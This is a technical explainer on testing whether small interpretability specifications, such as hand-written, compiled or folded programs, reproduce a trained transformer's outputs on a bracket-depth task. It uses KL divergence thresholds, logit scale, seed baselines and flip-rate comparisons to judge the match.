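# Testing whether a small specification reproduces a trained transformer's behaviour

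## Trained transformers and the specifications built to match them

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and produces, at each position, a score for every possible output symbol or label. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts gradually until the outputs are mostly right. Nobody chooses these numbers individually, so the people who train a network do not automatically know what procedure it follows. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out that procedure after training. They can state a finding as a specification, which is an explicit program, or a set of weights with a stated role for each part, that describes what they think the network computes. Anyone can then run the specification and the network on the same inputs and measure how far their outputs differ.

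Nearly all the evidence on this method comes from small networks that researchers trained on formal tasks, such as copying a string or checking brackets. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained a bracket-checking network with 104,448 weights, while large language models have billions. How much of the evidence applies to these larger models is an open question.

### Inside a transformer

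The input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and single brackets in a network for bracket strings. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length (64 numbers in McCann's network), and puts information about the token's position into the same vector. Each position then has its own vector, and every later component computes something from that vector and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because components only add to it, the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and each component's contribution.

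Attention heads carry information between positions. For the token at position i, a head computes a score s(i, j) for each position j from the start of the string up to i. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one,

a(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / Σ exp s(i, k), with the sum running over all k ≤ i,

and then outputs the average, under those weights, of a vector v(j) that it has computed at each position. If all the scores are equal, every token so far counts the same and the head outputs a plain average. If one score is far above the others, the head in effect copies from a single position.

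A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer consists of neurons and processes each position separately. In the simplest version, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The neuron then multiplies its own fixed vector by that output and adds the result to the stream. Because neurons can switch on and off, the network can test conditions, such as whether one quantity exceeds another, which it could not do by averaging alone.

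Each layer of the transformer is a set of heads followed by an MLP. McCann's network has two layers, with four heads and 256 neurons in each. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at each position into logits, one raw score for each possible output symbol. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities: p(k) = exp z(k) / Σ exp z(m), with the sum over all symbols m. For example, logits of 2 and 0 become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

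Most transformers also rescale the residual vector before each component uses it, which keeps the numbers in a steady range. This normalisation makes the computation harder to write as a program, because the rescaling factor depends on the whole vector.

### Counting brackets

A string of brackets is well nested if every closing bracket matches the most recent unmatched opening bracket and no opening bracket is left unmatched. The set of such strings is called a Dyck language. Dyck-3 has three types of bracket, such as ( ), [ ] and { }. In the bounded-depth version, nesting has a fixed maximum depth, so a device with finite memory can keep track of it.

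At every position, McCann's network outputs the bracket there, the depth (the number of opening brackets still unmatched, capped at 8), and whether the string has been valid so far. The training data mixed well-nested strings with random ones, all 2 to 62 tokens long.

A short specification computes the depth by assigning +1 to each opening bracket and −1 to each closing bracket. At every position, it averages the values of all tokens up to that point, then multiplies the average by the number of those tokens. The steps for the string "(()" are as follows.

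| Tokens so far | Value of the newest token | Average | Number of tokens | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (( | +1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (() | −1 | 1/3 | 3 | 1 |

The specification averages the values because the weights of an attention head always sum to one, so a head on its own cannot add them up, which would give the depth directly. A later step therefore has to bring in the length of the string. Each step of the specification corresponds to a part of a transformer: a head with equal scores does the averaging, the position information supplies the number of tokens, and an MLP layer combines the two. McCann's trained network contains a head that fits the first of these roles. The matrices that determine its attention scores have a small norm (0.37), and the matrices that determine what it adds to the stream have a large one (30.16), as one would expect of a head that averages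 evenly and passes on the result with a strong weight.

The last step can be done in more than one way. Neurons of the kind described above do not multiply two varying numbers exactly, but they can test whether the depth is at least k without multiplying. After n tokens, the depth is at least k exactly when the average minus k/n is zero or more, and the position information in McCann's network includes a signal of the form 1/n. Eight such tests give the depth up to the cap. A program that multiplies and a program that runs eight comparisons produce identical outputs on every well-nested string within the depth limit. They differ in mechanism, meaning the intermediate quantities and how each one affects the next and the output.

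This small specification can also be wrong. On the string ")(" it outputs −1 and then 0, but the final count of unmatched opening brackets should be 1, because the last bracket has no partner. Well-nested strings never expose this error, since their closing brackets never outnumber their opening ones. Random strings often do, and McCann's training data contained many of them. Anyone who offers the program as a description of the trained network is predicting that the network gives the same output on ")(", and running the network shows whether that prediction is right.

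A list of important components carries no such commitment. Interpretability papers often end in statements like "this head is an induction head", meaning that it finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. McCann objects that a sceptical reader cannot tell from any single such statement whether the researcher has found the mechanism or fitted a story to noise. A circuit, which is a small subset of the network's components and connections that suffices for some behaviour, can at least be run by switching off everything else. But it is still part of the original network, with its original weights, and the researcher's account of what each piece is for does not affect the result. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* that a circuit usually belongs to one input length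 and one input template, so it does not directly yield an algorithm for strings of any length. The depth program, by contrast, covers all lengths in three steps.

### Where a specification comes from

The most direct way to get a specification is to write it by hand, by studying the task and the network and deciding what each part should do. McCann's handwritten specification for the bracket network has 3 attention heads and 15 neurons. Nothing guaranteed that it would match the trained network at any point, and its internals do differ. It has the depth counter in the first head of the first layer, while the trained network has it in the third head. This difference is harmless because renumbering the heads within a layer doesn't change the output. The difference in size is harder to dismiss. The trained network relies on six of its eight heads, the other two contribute almost nothing, and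 none of its 256 neurons per layer is idle by McCann's measure.

Writing a transformer's weights by hand is tedious, but compilers can do it. In 2021, Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Its "select" operation marks which positions each position should draw on, and "aggregate" combines the values at those positions. Together they represent an attention head, while operations that act on one position at a time represent the MLP. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues published Tracr, which compiles a RASP program into the weights of a working transformer without any training.

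*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent successor, a language of the same name with its own compiler. An ALTA program has variables, attention heads and a function for the MLP. An interpreter runs the program symbolically, and the compiler produces weights θ such that the transformer's output T(x, θ) equals the interpreter's output on every input x, up to numerical approximation. Each possible value of a categorical variable has its own coordinate in the residual stream, which is 1 when the variable has that value and 0 otherwise. The compiler turns the MLP function into a list of if-then rules and gives each rule a neuron that is on exactly when the rule's conditions hold.

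One example in Shaw and colleagues computes parity, which is whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Every position stores a bit, which starts as the input symbol, and a flag "done", which starts as true only at the first position. In each layer, two heads fetch the bit and the flag from the position to the left. If a position is not done and its left neighbour is, the MLP replaces its bit with the parity of the two bits and sets its flag to done. On the input 1, 0, 1, the second position becomes 1 in the first layer, the third becomes 0 in the second layer, and the output is 1, 1, 0. Each layer finishes one more position, so a string of N symbols needs N − 1 layers, all with the same weights.

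The compiler adds nothing to a program beyond the encoding, so a compiled specification "encodes whatever the spec author wrote", as McCann puts it. The compiler's guarantee covers the step from program to compiled weights, but not whether a separately trained network does the same thing. The two may produce different outputs, or the same outputs by mechanisms that must differ. For example, a trained network with two layers may compute parity correctly on strings of ten symbols, but it cannot do so by passing a bit along nine layers.

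Compiled transformers also differ from trained ones in their output probabilities. ALTA does not model probabilistic outputs. A compiled ALTA network produces a final vector with 1 for the answer and 0 elsewhere, then selects the largest entry. With two possible answers, applying softmax to this vector gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, however clear-cut the program's answer is. A trained network that has mastered its task puts nearly all its probability on one symbol. To compare the two networks' probabilities, the specification therefore has to include the probabilities that the program's answer stands for, as well as the program's rules.

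Extraction goes the other way, from trained weights to a program. Huang and colleagues prove that a transformer built like GPT-2 translates exactly into a program in their own dialect of RASP if each normalisation step acts as a fixed linear map. Attention heads become select and aggregate operations, MLP layers become operations on single positions, and the final matrix becomes a projection onto logits. The program performs the same computation as the network, so their outputs always match. Because the program is enormous, they prune operations that have little effect and, where they can, replace fitted matrices with ready-made ones from a library, such as one that picks out the previous position. The shortened program's output can differ from the network's, and they measure how often it does. Most of the program's content comes from the network, but the researchers choose what is in the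 library and how much disagreement to accept.

The last kind of specification is the trained network itself after some tidying. McCann turned to it partly because Tracr was unavailable on the computers in use, and partly out of the worry that a compiled program reflects its author more than the network. The tidying deals with normalisation. The version in this network, RMSNorm, divides a vector x by its root mean square r and then multiplies each coordinate by a gain that training has set. Whatever matrix W comes next acts on the result, and since

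W · diag(g) · x / r = (W · diag(g)) · x / r,

one can merge the gains g into W and forget about them. Only the division by r remains. McCann then notes a role for each part: this head counts depth, that head matches bracket families. The outcome is a folded network with labels, which McCann calls a "constructive spec".

Training determined everything in the folded network except its labels. Its outputs can differ from those of the original network only through rounding, and McCann acknowledges that the difference between the two sets of weights is zero by construction. For the behavioural test, McCann therefore compared the trained network with the correct answers of the bracket algorithm, and the result was 1.74 times the threshold. Swapping the labels "counts depth" and "matches families" would not change any of the folded network's outputs, so agreement between outputs cannot support the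 labels, which need a different kind of test.

### How small a specification has to be

People who work with specifications usually want them small, but their measures of size do not always agree. The number of lines is the easiest to read off, but it is also the easiest to abuse. In the RASP dialect of Huang and colleagues, a select operation may contain an arbitrary matrix and still fit on one line. With a vocabulary of 40 tokens, as in the bracket network, a matrix that relates tokens to tokens has 1,600 entries, and one that relates 64 positions to 64 positions has 4,096. An operation on single positions can contain even more, since the language allows any function there, including a whole MLP.

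Counting neurons avoids that problem but introduces another, because the number of neurons depends on how the function is encoded. Shaw and colleagues give the example of checking whether a string of N letters, from an alphabet of K, belongs to a vocabulary of V words. A table with one entry for each possible string needs K to the power N neurons, while a list of rules needs V. For five-letter English words and a vocabulary of 10,000, the table needs nearly twelve million neurons and the list needs ten thousand. According to Shaw and colleagues, Tracr compiles functions of several variables into dense tables like this one, and avoiding them was one of the reasons for building ALTA.

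A third measure is the number of free parameters, the numbers that someone had to fit or choose. By this count the folded bracket network is hardly smaller than the original, because merging the gains removes only a few hundred of 104,448 parameters.

Program text and fitted numbers can both be measured in bits. At 16 bits per weight, the bracket network takes about 1.7 million bits. The depth program takes 1,200, assuming a generous 150 characters at 8 bits each. A library of ready-made matrices can shorten a specification, because choosing one of 32 matrices takes 5 bits, while writing out a fitted matrix of 1,600 entries takes 25,600. The measure still depends on the language, since someone must define the library beforehand, and a program looks short partly because its reader already knows what its words mean.

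A specification's size matters because a large enough one can match the network without explaining it. An exact copy of the network matches on every input and passes any threshold, but we learn nothing from it about how the network works. A table of the network's answers is no better. Dyck-3 has six bracket symbols, so a table for strings of ten tokens alone would need about 60 million entries, and it would not cover strings of eleven. A program of 1,200 bits cannot store answers to ten million strings, so if it matches the network on all of them, it must have captured some regularity in the network's behaviour. If a specification has as many free parameters as the network, it has room to store many answers, so a match is weaker evidence that it has captured a regularity.

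The unpruned programs of Huang and colleagues are even worse than a copy in this respect. Their translation gives a separate variable to each path that information can take through the network. It starts with two variables, one for tokens and one for positions. In a network with four heads per layer, it has 11 after the first layer, and the same rule gives 56 after the second and 281 after the third. The program is exact at every depth, but it soon has too many variables for anyone to read.

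There is still a case for the large specification, the folded network. McCann prefers it to the hand-written one because it keeps the trained network's method of computation, so nobody can blame a failed test on a coarse description. The neurons' activity gives some support to the concern about coarseness. Over 220,738 sampled inputs, the first MLP layer showed 67,313 different on-off patterns and the second showed 145,834. The hand-written specification's fifteen neurons allow at most 32,768 patterns, so it could not reproduce this variety. But the count does not show how much of the variety matters, because many patterns may lead to the same output. A description that left out those differences would be better.

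A specification can also be larger than the data can justify. Shaw and colleagues call a program minimal with respect to a training set if removing any of certain components would change some prediction on that set. They prove that when a program is not minimal, some parameters of the compiled network can be changed freely without affecting any prediction on the training set. Similarly, a specification of a trained network may contain a rule that none of the test inputs triggers. The rule makes the specification larger, and a perfect match on those inputs is no evidence for it. The depth program's treatment of ")(" is an example if the test strings are all well nested.

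### Networks written by a language model

Until recently, anyone who wanted a program in the form of weights had to write the weights by hand or use a compiler such as Tracr. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026), a blog post from MIT, reported that a general-purpose language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could also write them. It wrote the weights of small game-playing networks from scratch, and these networks outplayed ones trained for 100 million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

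In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute spent three days repeating the MIT group's main experiments. Astra received the rules and source code of a miniature version of the game Breakout and had to return all 20,486 weights of a network in one reply, without running any code. Three attempts scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with the 517 reported by the MIT group. The Turing group then asked Astra to write networks for mirrored and upside-down versions of the game that exist nowhere else. The new networks averaged 515 on both, while the network for the ordinary game scored 0.5 and 0.0 on them, so it is unlikely that Astra was reproducing a network from its training data.

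Goworek and colleagues note that the PPO baselines were probably weak, so the form of these networks is more informative than their scores. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in the original Breakout network are non-zero, and only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer have any effect. Two of them track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land. The second layer moves the paddle there. Weights run as high as 1,000, which makes the units act as switches. In a network that PPO trained for the same game, nearly every weight is non-zero and none is larger than 9. Astra therefore produced a compiled specification, with a language model in place of the compiler. The Breakout network is not a transformer, but *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 21 written transformers for language tasks, where 99% of the parameters are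 exactly zero and 95% of the rest are small integers or powers of two.

Networks like these are easy to turn back into programs. Goworek and colleagues gave the Breakout network's weights to Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and told them not to run the network. Each model wrote a Python program that picks the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The two models did equally well on written networks that play badly, one of which scores 1 point, and their programs reproduced the mistakes. A specification has to match what the network does, whether or not the network does its task well.

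This work calls for some caution. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, credits the MIT group with releasing its complete logs but finds that some of its eight experiments cover thousands of trials while others rest on three or four correct answers. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, wants to separate what a model can do with raw weights alone from what it can do when it also has code to run. Repairing existing networks looks harder than writing new ones. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for this skill, finds that models can write working control policies from scratch but lack the precision for careful fixes. Most of the Turing replication's results come from one to five runs, and the two model families under study wrote most of its code, which nobody outside the group has reviewed.

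None of this is evidence that trained networks contain short programs, because a language model put the short programs into the written networks. Goworek and colleagues also asked Astra, on the same terms, for the weights of a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task for which nobody has a short set of rules. Its networks averaged 49.6% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gets 82.0%, and a trained network of the same shape gets 96.7%.

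## KL divergence and what a threshold on it allows

Comparing a specification with a network takes a number for how far apart their outputs are. The usual choice is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the same symbols. For distributions P and Q,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) log [P(k) / Q(k)], with the sum running over all symbols k.

This is the average log ratio between the two probabilities, where each symbol counts as often as it occurs under P. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. A small example with three symbols:

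| Symbol | P | Q | log(P/Q) | P × log(P/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.336 | 0.2355 |
| b | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.405 | −0.0811 |
| c | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.693 | −0.0693 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | | 0.0851 |

So KL(P‖Q) is 0.085 nats. In the other direction the weights come from Q, and KL(Q‖P) is 0.092.

The two directions have similar values here, but one can be finite while the other is infinite. Suppose the specification for the bracket task gives depth 1 a probability of 1, while the network gives depths 0, 1 and 2 probabilities of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. KL(specification‖network) has one nonzero term, log(1/0.98), which is 0.020 nats. KL(network‖specification) contains the term 0.01 × log(0.01/0), which is infinite. A network with finite logits gives every symbol a nonzero probability, so this divergence is infinite for any specification, however good, that gives a single answer a probability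 of 1.

McCann puts the specification first, which avoids the problem of infinite divergence. McCann defends this choice by arguing that a specification that rules out the network's preferred answer does not explain the network. That argument better supports the opposite direction, because KL(network‖specification) is infinite when the specification rules out that answer. If the specification allows only one answer and the network gives it a probability of 0.001, KL(specification‖network) is 6.9 nats, which is large but finite.

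Jensen–Shannon divergence also avoids the infinity. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) uses it to compare language models with copies whose weights have fewer bits. It takes the KL divergence of each distribution from the average of the two, then averages the results. It never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, which has the drawback that a confident wrong answer stands out less in a mean.

### Specifications that give one answer

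Call the specification's answer at some position y. If P(y) = 1, every other term of the sum is zero, and

KL(specification‖network) = −log Q(y).

The average of −log Q(y) over the test positions is the network's cross-entropy on the specified answers. If those answers are also the training labels, training minimises this quantity. In general, cross-entropy equals the entropy of P plus KL(P‖Q). *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) uses this identity to prove that training a model to predict the next token minimises the KL divergence from the data to the model, because the entropy of the data is constant. A specification with one answer per position has zero entropy, so its divergence from the network is the network's loss, as McCann acknowledges.

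Specifications that give the same answers therefore get the same score. For example, the depth program that multiplies, the one that makes eight comparisons, and a table that lists the correct depth for every test string all score the same. Someone who already had the answers could compute the score without running a specification. Once a specification's answers are right, only a change in the network can improve the score.

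The test can still reject a specification whose answers are wrong. On ")(", for example, the simple depth program ends with 0, but the correct depth is 1. If the network gives 1 a probability of 0.9999, it gives the program's answer at most 0.0001, so the divergence at that position is at least 9.2 nats. Among specifications that give a single answer at each position, the one that always gives the network's top prediction has the lowest divergence, even where the network is mistaken.

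### When the next symbol is uncertain

Bracket depth has a correct answer, but in many sequences more than one symbol could come next. The best prediction is then a distribution, and a specification has to get every probability in it right.

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers on Mess3, a process of this kind with three hidden states and three symbols. At each step, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x and otherwise stays put. It then emits the new state's symbol with probability α, and otherwise emits one of the other two, each equally likely. A predictor sees only the symbols and has to infer the state with Bayes' rule.

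In one of the paper's settings, x = 0.15 and α = 0.6. After a single 0, the best prediction gives probability 0.392 to another 0 and 0.304 to each of the other two symbols. A network that assigned them 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 would also rank 0 first, but its divergence from the best prediction would be 0.024 nats. To stay below 10⁻⁴ nats, it would have to give 0 a probability between about 0.385 and 0.399, assuming it splits the rest evenly.

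In this setting the divergence can separate two procedures even on inputs where they share a top answer. Bayes' rule is recursive, since each new symbol updates the result of the previous update, whereas an attention head handles all earlier positions in parallel. Piotrowski and colleagues propose that the first attention layer computes a constrained version of the rule. It starts from the long-run probabilities of the hidden states and adds a separate correction for each symbol seen so far, multiplied by 1 − 3x for every step back. We can treat both rules as specifications and compare their predictions for a run of 0s:

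| Symbols so far | Bayes' rule, probability of 0 | Constrained rule, probability of 0 | KL(Bayes‖constrained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.392 | 0.392 | 0 |
| 0 0 | 0.422 | 0.424 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0 0 0 | 0.433 | 0.442 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0 0 0 0 | 0.438 | 0.452 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

A threshold of 10⁻⁴ would let the constrained rule stand in for Bayes' rule after two symbols but not after three.

Piotrowski and colleagues used KL divergence to compare the trained networks' predictions with the optimal probabilities. One layer with two heads was enough for a low divergence at all the settings of x and α that they tried. A single head did worse when x was above 1/3. Above that value, 1 − 3x is negative, so a symbol's influence changes sign with every step back, and attention weights can't be negative. They tested the constrained rule on the network's internal vectors rather than on its predictions, because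 in their account the MLP layer then turns the constrained result into something close to the full Bayesian one.

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) applies the same measure to sequences of five symbols in which each symbol depends on the previous two. A transformer construction that attends only to exact matches of the recent context has the same divergence from the true probabilities as plain frequency counts. If it also gives some weight to partial matches, its divergence approaches that of the best possible predictor. Here too, the whole distribution provides information about the procedure that the top symbol does not.

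Researchers sometimes use a difference in loss instead of KL divergence, though the two can differ. In *Learning Source Structure* (2026), the "gap to Bayes" is a transformer's loss per token minus that of an ideal Bayesian predictor. If the test sequences come from the same mix of sources that the ideal predictor assumes, the gap equals the expected KL divergence between their predictions. If the tester instead fixes some properties of the source, the gap can be negative, unlike a KL divergence.

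### What a mean of 10⁻⁴ nats amounts to

McCann requires a mean KL divergence below 10⁻⁴ nats over all test strings, positions and outputs. If the network gives the right symbol y the same probability Q(y) in every case, then at this threshold −log Q(y) = 0.0001 and Q(y) ≈ 0.9999.

For specifications that output probabilities, total variation is easier to picture. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, and also the largest difference between the probabilities they can give to any event. Pinsker's inequality puts a limit on it:

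total variation ≤ √(KL/2).

A KL divergence of 10⁻⁴ nats limits total variation to 0.0071. The inequality also holds for averages over positions, because the average of the square roots of a set of numbers never exceeds the square root of the numbers' average. The Mess3 example comes close to the limit, since raising 0.392 to 0.399 gives a KL divergence of 10⁻⁴ nats and a total variation of 0.0069. If the specification gives a single answer, total variation is 1 − Q(y), or 0.0001 when the error is the same at every position. The same threshold therefore allows probabilities to be off by 0.7 percentage points when the next symbol is highly uncertain, but only by 0.01 points when it is certain.

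The divergence also measures how quickly a sequence of symbols reveals whether it came from the specification or the network. If the odds start even and the specification is the source, each symbol shifts the log odds towards the specification by KL(specification‖network) on average. At 0.0001 nats per symbol, reaching odds of 20 to 1 (log 20, or 3.0 nats) takes about 30,000 symbols, or about 480 of the longest strings in McCann's training data. If the network is the source and samples symbols from its probabilities, a specification with one answer per position will probably be rejected sooner. The network picks a symbol that the specification rules out about once in 10,000 draws, and one such symbol is enough to show that the network is the source.

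A mean KL divergence within 10⁻⁴ nats can still include large errors at a few positions. If the network gives the right symbol a probability of 0.001, the divergence at that position is 6.9 nats. If the network is perfect everywhere else, the mean stays within 10⁻⁴ with one such position in about 69,000, or 145 in ten million. Less confident mistakes can be more frequent. When the top answer is wrong, the right symbol has a probability of at most one half, so the divergence is at least log 2, or 0.69 nats. A mean of 10⁻⁴ therefore allows at most one wrong top answer in about 6,900 positions.

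### The effect of logit scale

A network's divergence from a specification with one answer depends heavily on the size of its logits. With two possible answers and a logit gap of g in favour of the right one, Q(y) = 1/(1 + exp(−g)), so

KL(specification‖network) = log(1 + exp(−g)) ≈ exp(−g)

once g is more than about 3. Getting down to 10⁻⁴ takes a gap of 9.2. If we multiply all the logits by 1.1, the divergence falls to 0.4 × 10⁻⁴. If we multiply them by 0.9, it rises to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. The network's top answers stay the same throughout, but it passes the test in one case and fails in the other. The number of possible answers matters too, since the wrong ones add up. With eight wrong depths, all g below the right one, the divergence is about 8 exp(−g), and the gap has to be 11.3.

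For this reason, a network can keep improving its score after it has stopped making mistakes by enlarging its logits. Anything in training that keeps the weights small limits this improvement. McCann originally planned to use an L1 penalty, which penalises the absolute size of the weights. At the end of training this penalty added about 0.024 to the loss, and McCann found that it would have kept the cross-entropy at around 10⁻³, ten times the threshold, so even a specification with perfect answers would have failed. McCann replaced it with weight decay, which also discourages large weights but does not keep the cross-entropy that high.

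The divergence also depends on the scale of the specification's logits. For example, ALTA's compiled networks give their answer a probability of only 0.73 when there are two options. If the trained network gives the same answer a probability of 0.9999, the divergence is 1.9 nats, even though the two agree on everything a user would care about. One could fit a single scale factor to the specification's logits before comparing probabilities. This adds one free parameter, and the divergence then measures how the network's confidence varies from one input to another.

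### Choosing a threshold

McCann gives two reasons for setting the threshold at 10⁻⁴. The first is that, with 10,000 test strings, doubling the test set should reveal no new disagreements. The second is that any disagreement at this level is within the noise of the network's own softmax temperature (the scale of its logits). The first doesn't follow from the threshold. At the average training length of 32 tokens, with three outputs per position, 10,000 strings contain 960,000 scored answers, and a mean divergence of 10⁻⁴ allows 138 of them to be wrong. The second correctly identifies the logit scale as a source of divergence, but this divergence isn't noise, because the same weights produce the same excess on every run.

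A threshold could be based on numerical noise, because it makes no sense to require a specification to match a network more closely than the network matches itself under rounding. Language models often run in bf16, a 16-bit number format, and *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) reports that their logits then fall on a grid with steps of 0.0625 to 0.25. Rounding to a grid with step h produces errors with a variance of h²/12, and for small errors the divergence is about half the variance of the logit errors under the network's distribution. If the probability is spread over many tokens, the divergence is up to 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ nats for the finest step and 2.6 × 10⁻³ for the coarsest. If a network gives one of two answers a probability of 0.9999, the finest step produces a divergence of only about 3 × 10⁻⁸ nats. A threshold of 10⁻⁴ nats is therefore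 below the rounding noise of some language models but thousands of times above that of a confident network on a formal task.

A threshold can also be based on the divergence between seeds, meaning networks that differ only in their random starting point. If a specification diverges more from a network than another seed does, a retrained network predicts the original's outputs better than the specification. McCann compared the folded bracket network with four other seeds and found divergences from 2.35 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.90 × 10⁻⁴. Three of the four seeds pass the threshold, which therefore falls inside this range. But these networks shared their input and output weights, which may have made their outputs more alike.

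Language models are much further apart. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) compared seven seeds of Pythia 410M, a language model with 410 million weights, on 10,000 texts. The divergence between seeds was around 0.1 bits (0.07 nats) per byte. Late in training, versions saved 1,000 steps apart differed by 0.01 to 0.05 bits per byte, and models of different sizes differed by 0.15 to 1.7. A specification of one of these models could diverge from it by far more than 10⁻⁴ and still be closer to it than a second seed.

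These figures are specific to one way of estimating the divergence. Kishino and colleagues estimate it from how much the difference between two models' log probabilities varies across whole texts, and they find a median of 0.44 bits per byte when weights are stored in 8 bits instead of 16. Felicio compares the distributions token by token and finds a median of 0.0009 nats per token when weights are rounded to 8 bits. The models and rounding methods also differ, but the gap is so large that a threshold chosen for one estimator should not be applied to the other. Even the smaller figure is nine times McCann's threshold, so an 8-bit copy of a language model would typically fail as a specification of the original under that threshold.

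Simple baselines are a third option. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, trained small add-on networks to reproduce what reasoning training had changed in a language model with 7 billion weights. They report how often the top prediction differs from the target's:

| Model compared with the target | Different top prediction |
|---|---|
| The model before reasoning training | 39.2% |
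| The target with its old MLP layers put back | 28.5% |
| Old MLP layers with add-on networks, about 10 units active per layer at each token | 9.2% |
| Old MLP layers after retraining to match the target | 8.5% |

An error of 9.2% is hard to judge without a comparison. It is close to the realistic best case of 8.5% and far below the 28.5% error of a crude substitute. KL divergence followed the same pattern in the experiment.

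For the bracket network, McCann made a deliberately damaged copy by averaging the output weights for depths 0 and 1, for 2 and 3, and so on. Its divergence was 0.226 nats, compared with 2.32 × 10⁻⁴ for the intact network on the same inputs. The copy can't distinguish the two depths in a pair, so it gives the right one a probability of about one half. This adds 0.69 nats on one output out of three, or 0.23 on average, which accounts for the measured divergence. The test therefore easily detects a network that has lost half of its depth information. A baseline that fails less often, such as a copy that is wrong only at depths above six, would be more informative.

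### Divergence and changed decisions

A threshold can also be based on the flip rate, which is the share of positions where the most likely next token changes. Felicio studied this in 802 altered copies of 19 open language models with 1 to 72 billion weights. There were nine families of alterations, including rounding the weights, deleting some of them, removing whole layers and adding random noise. Felicio ran each copy and its original on the same text, taken from one of five collections. At every position, Felicio recorded the KL divergence from the original to the copy, the total variation, and whether the most likely next token had changed.

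Total variation was nearly equal to the flip rate, with no constant fitted to the data. The ratio of flip rate to total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. A mean total variation of 0.02 therefore meant that about 2% of the top tokens had changed.

The number of flips is roughly proportional to the square root of KL divergence. If an alteration moves the logits by a small amount ε, the gap between the top two tokens moves in proportion to ε, and so does the number of flips. KL divergence is at its minimum when nothing changes, so it grows with ε². For one model on one collection of text, all nine families followed nearly the same curve, but the constant of proportionality varied fourfold across combinations of model and text, from 0.130 to 0.565.

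Most of this variation comes from averaging before taking the root. Suppose one copy has a divergence of 0.01 nats at each of 100 tokens, while another has 1 nat at a single token and zero at the rest. Both have a mean KL of 0.01, so both have a √KL of 0.1. Taking the root at each token first gives averages of 0.1 for the first copy and 0.01 for the second. The second copy can change at most one of the hundred decisions, while the first could change a decision at any token. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, most tokens are nearly certain and most of the divergence comes from a few, so a given mean KL implies fewer changed decisions than on ordinary prose. Total variation avoids the problem because it is already proportional to ε at each token.

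Felicio then took pairs of copies whose flip rates differ by at least 10% and counted how often each measure gives the smaller divergence to the copy with more flips:

| Pairs of copies | Misordered by KL | Misordered by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

KL divergence reliably ranks candidate specifications for one network on one set of inputs, which is how McCann uses it for the intact and damaged bracket networks, but it is a poor way to compare the quality of specifications for different tasks.

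Felicio registered predictions for two further experiments before generating the data. In the first, on a new collection of Python code, the ratio of flips to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models. Three predictions about KL each failed for at least half of the models. One of these, that all the families would stay within 5.5% of a common curve, failed for every model, although Felicio notes that it was stricter than the original finding and would have failed on most of the earlier data too. The second experiment used three new models and practical compression software. The ratio stayed within the earlier range for 37 of 38 compressed copies. Some predictions about total variation also failed, as the ratio fell below the registered range on code for two models, with a median of 0.91 for one of them.

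Total variation also predicted the acceptance rate better than KL in speculative decoding, where a small model drafts tokens and a larger one accepts or rejects them. Its average error was 1.1% to 2.4%, while KL's was 2.5% to 5.1% on maths problems and 18% to 22% on code.

Felicio proves that the top answer at a position can change only if the total variation there is at least half the original model's margin, the difference between its two highest probabilities. The proof covers any two distributions, so it applies to specifications too. Combined with Pinsker's inequality, it guarantees the same top answer whenever the KL divergence is below half the square of the margin. In the Mess3 example, the margin after one 0 is 0.088, so any divergence below 0.0039 nats leaves the top answer unchanged.

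The ratio near one is an empirical finding about compression, and the proven bound allows many more flips than compression causes. Felicio attributes the ratio to compression disturbing logits much as random noise would. The measurements cover divergences from 10⁻³ to about 2 nats, all above McCann's threshold. A handwritten specification is not a slightly disturbed copy of the network, so the ratio may not hold for it. If the specification gives one answer per position and the network always assigns that answer probability 0.9999, the total variation is 0.0001 and there are no flips.

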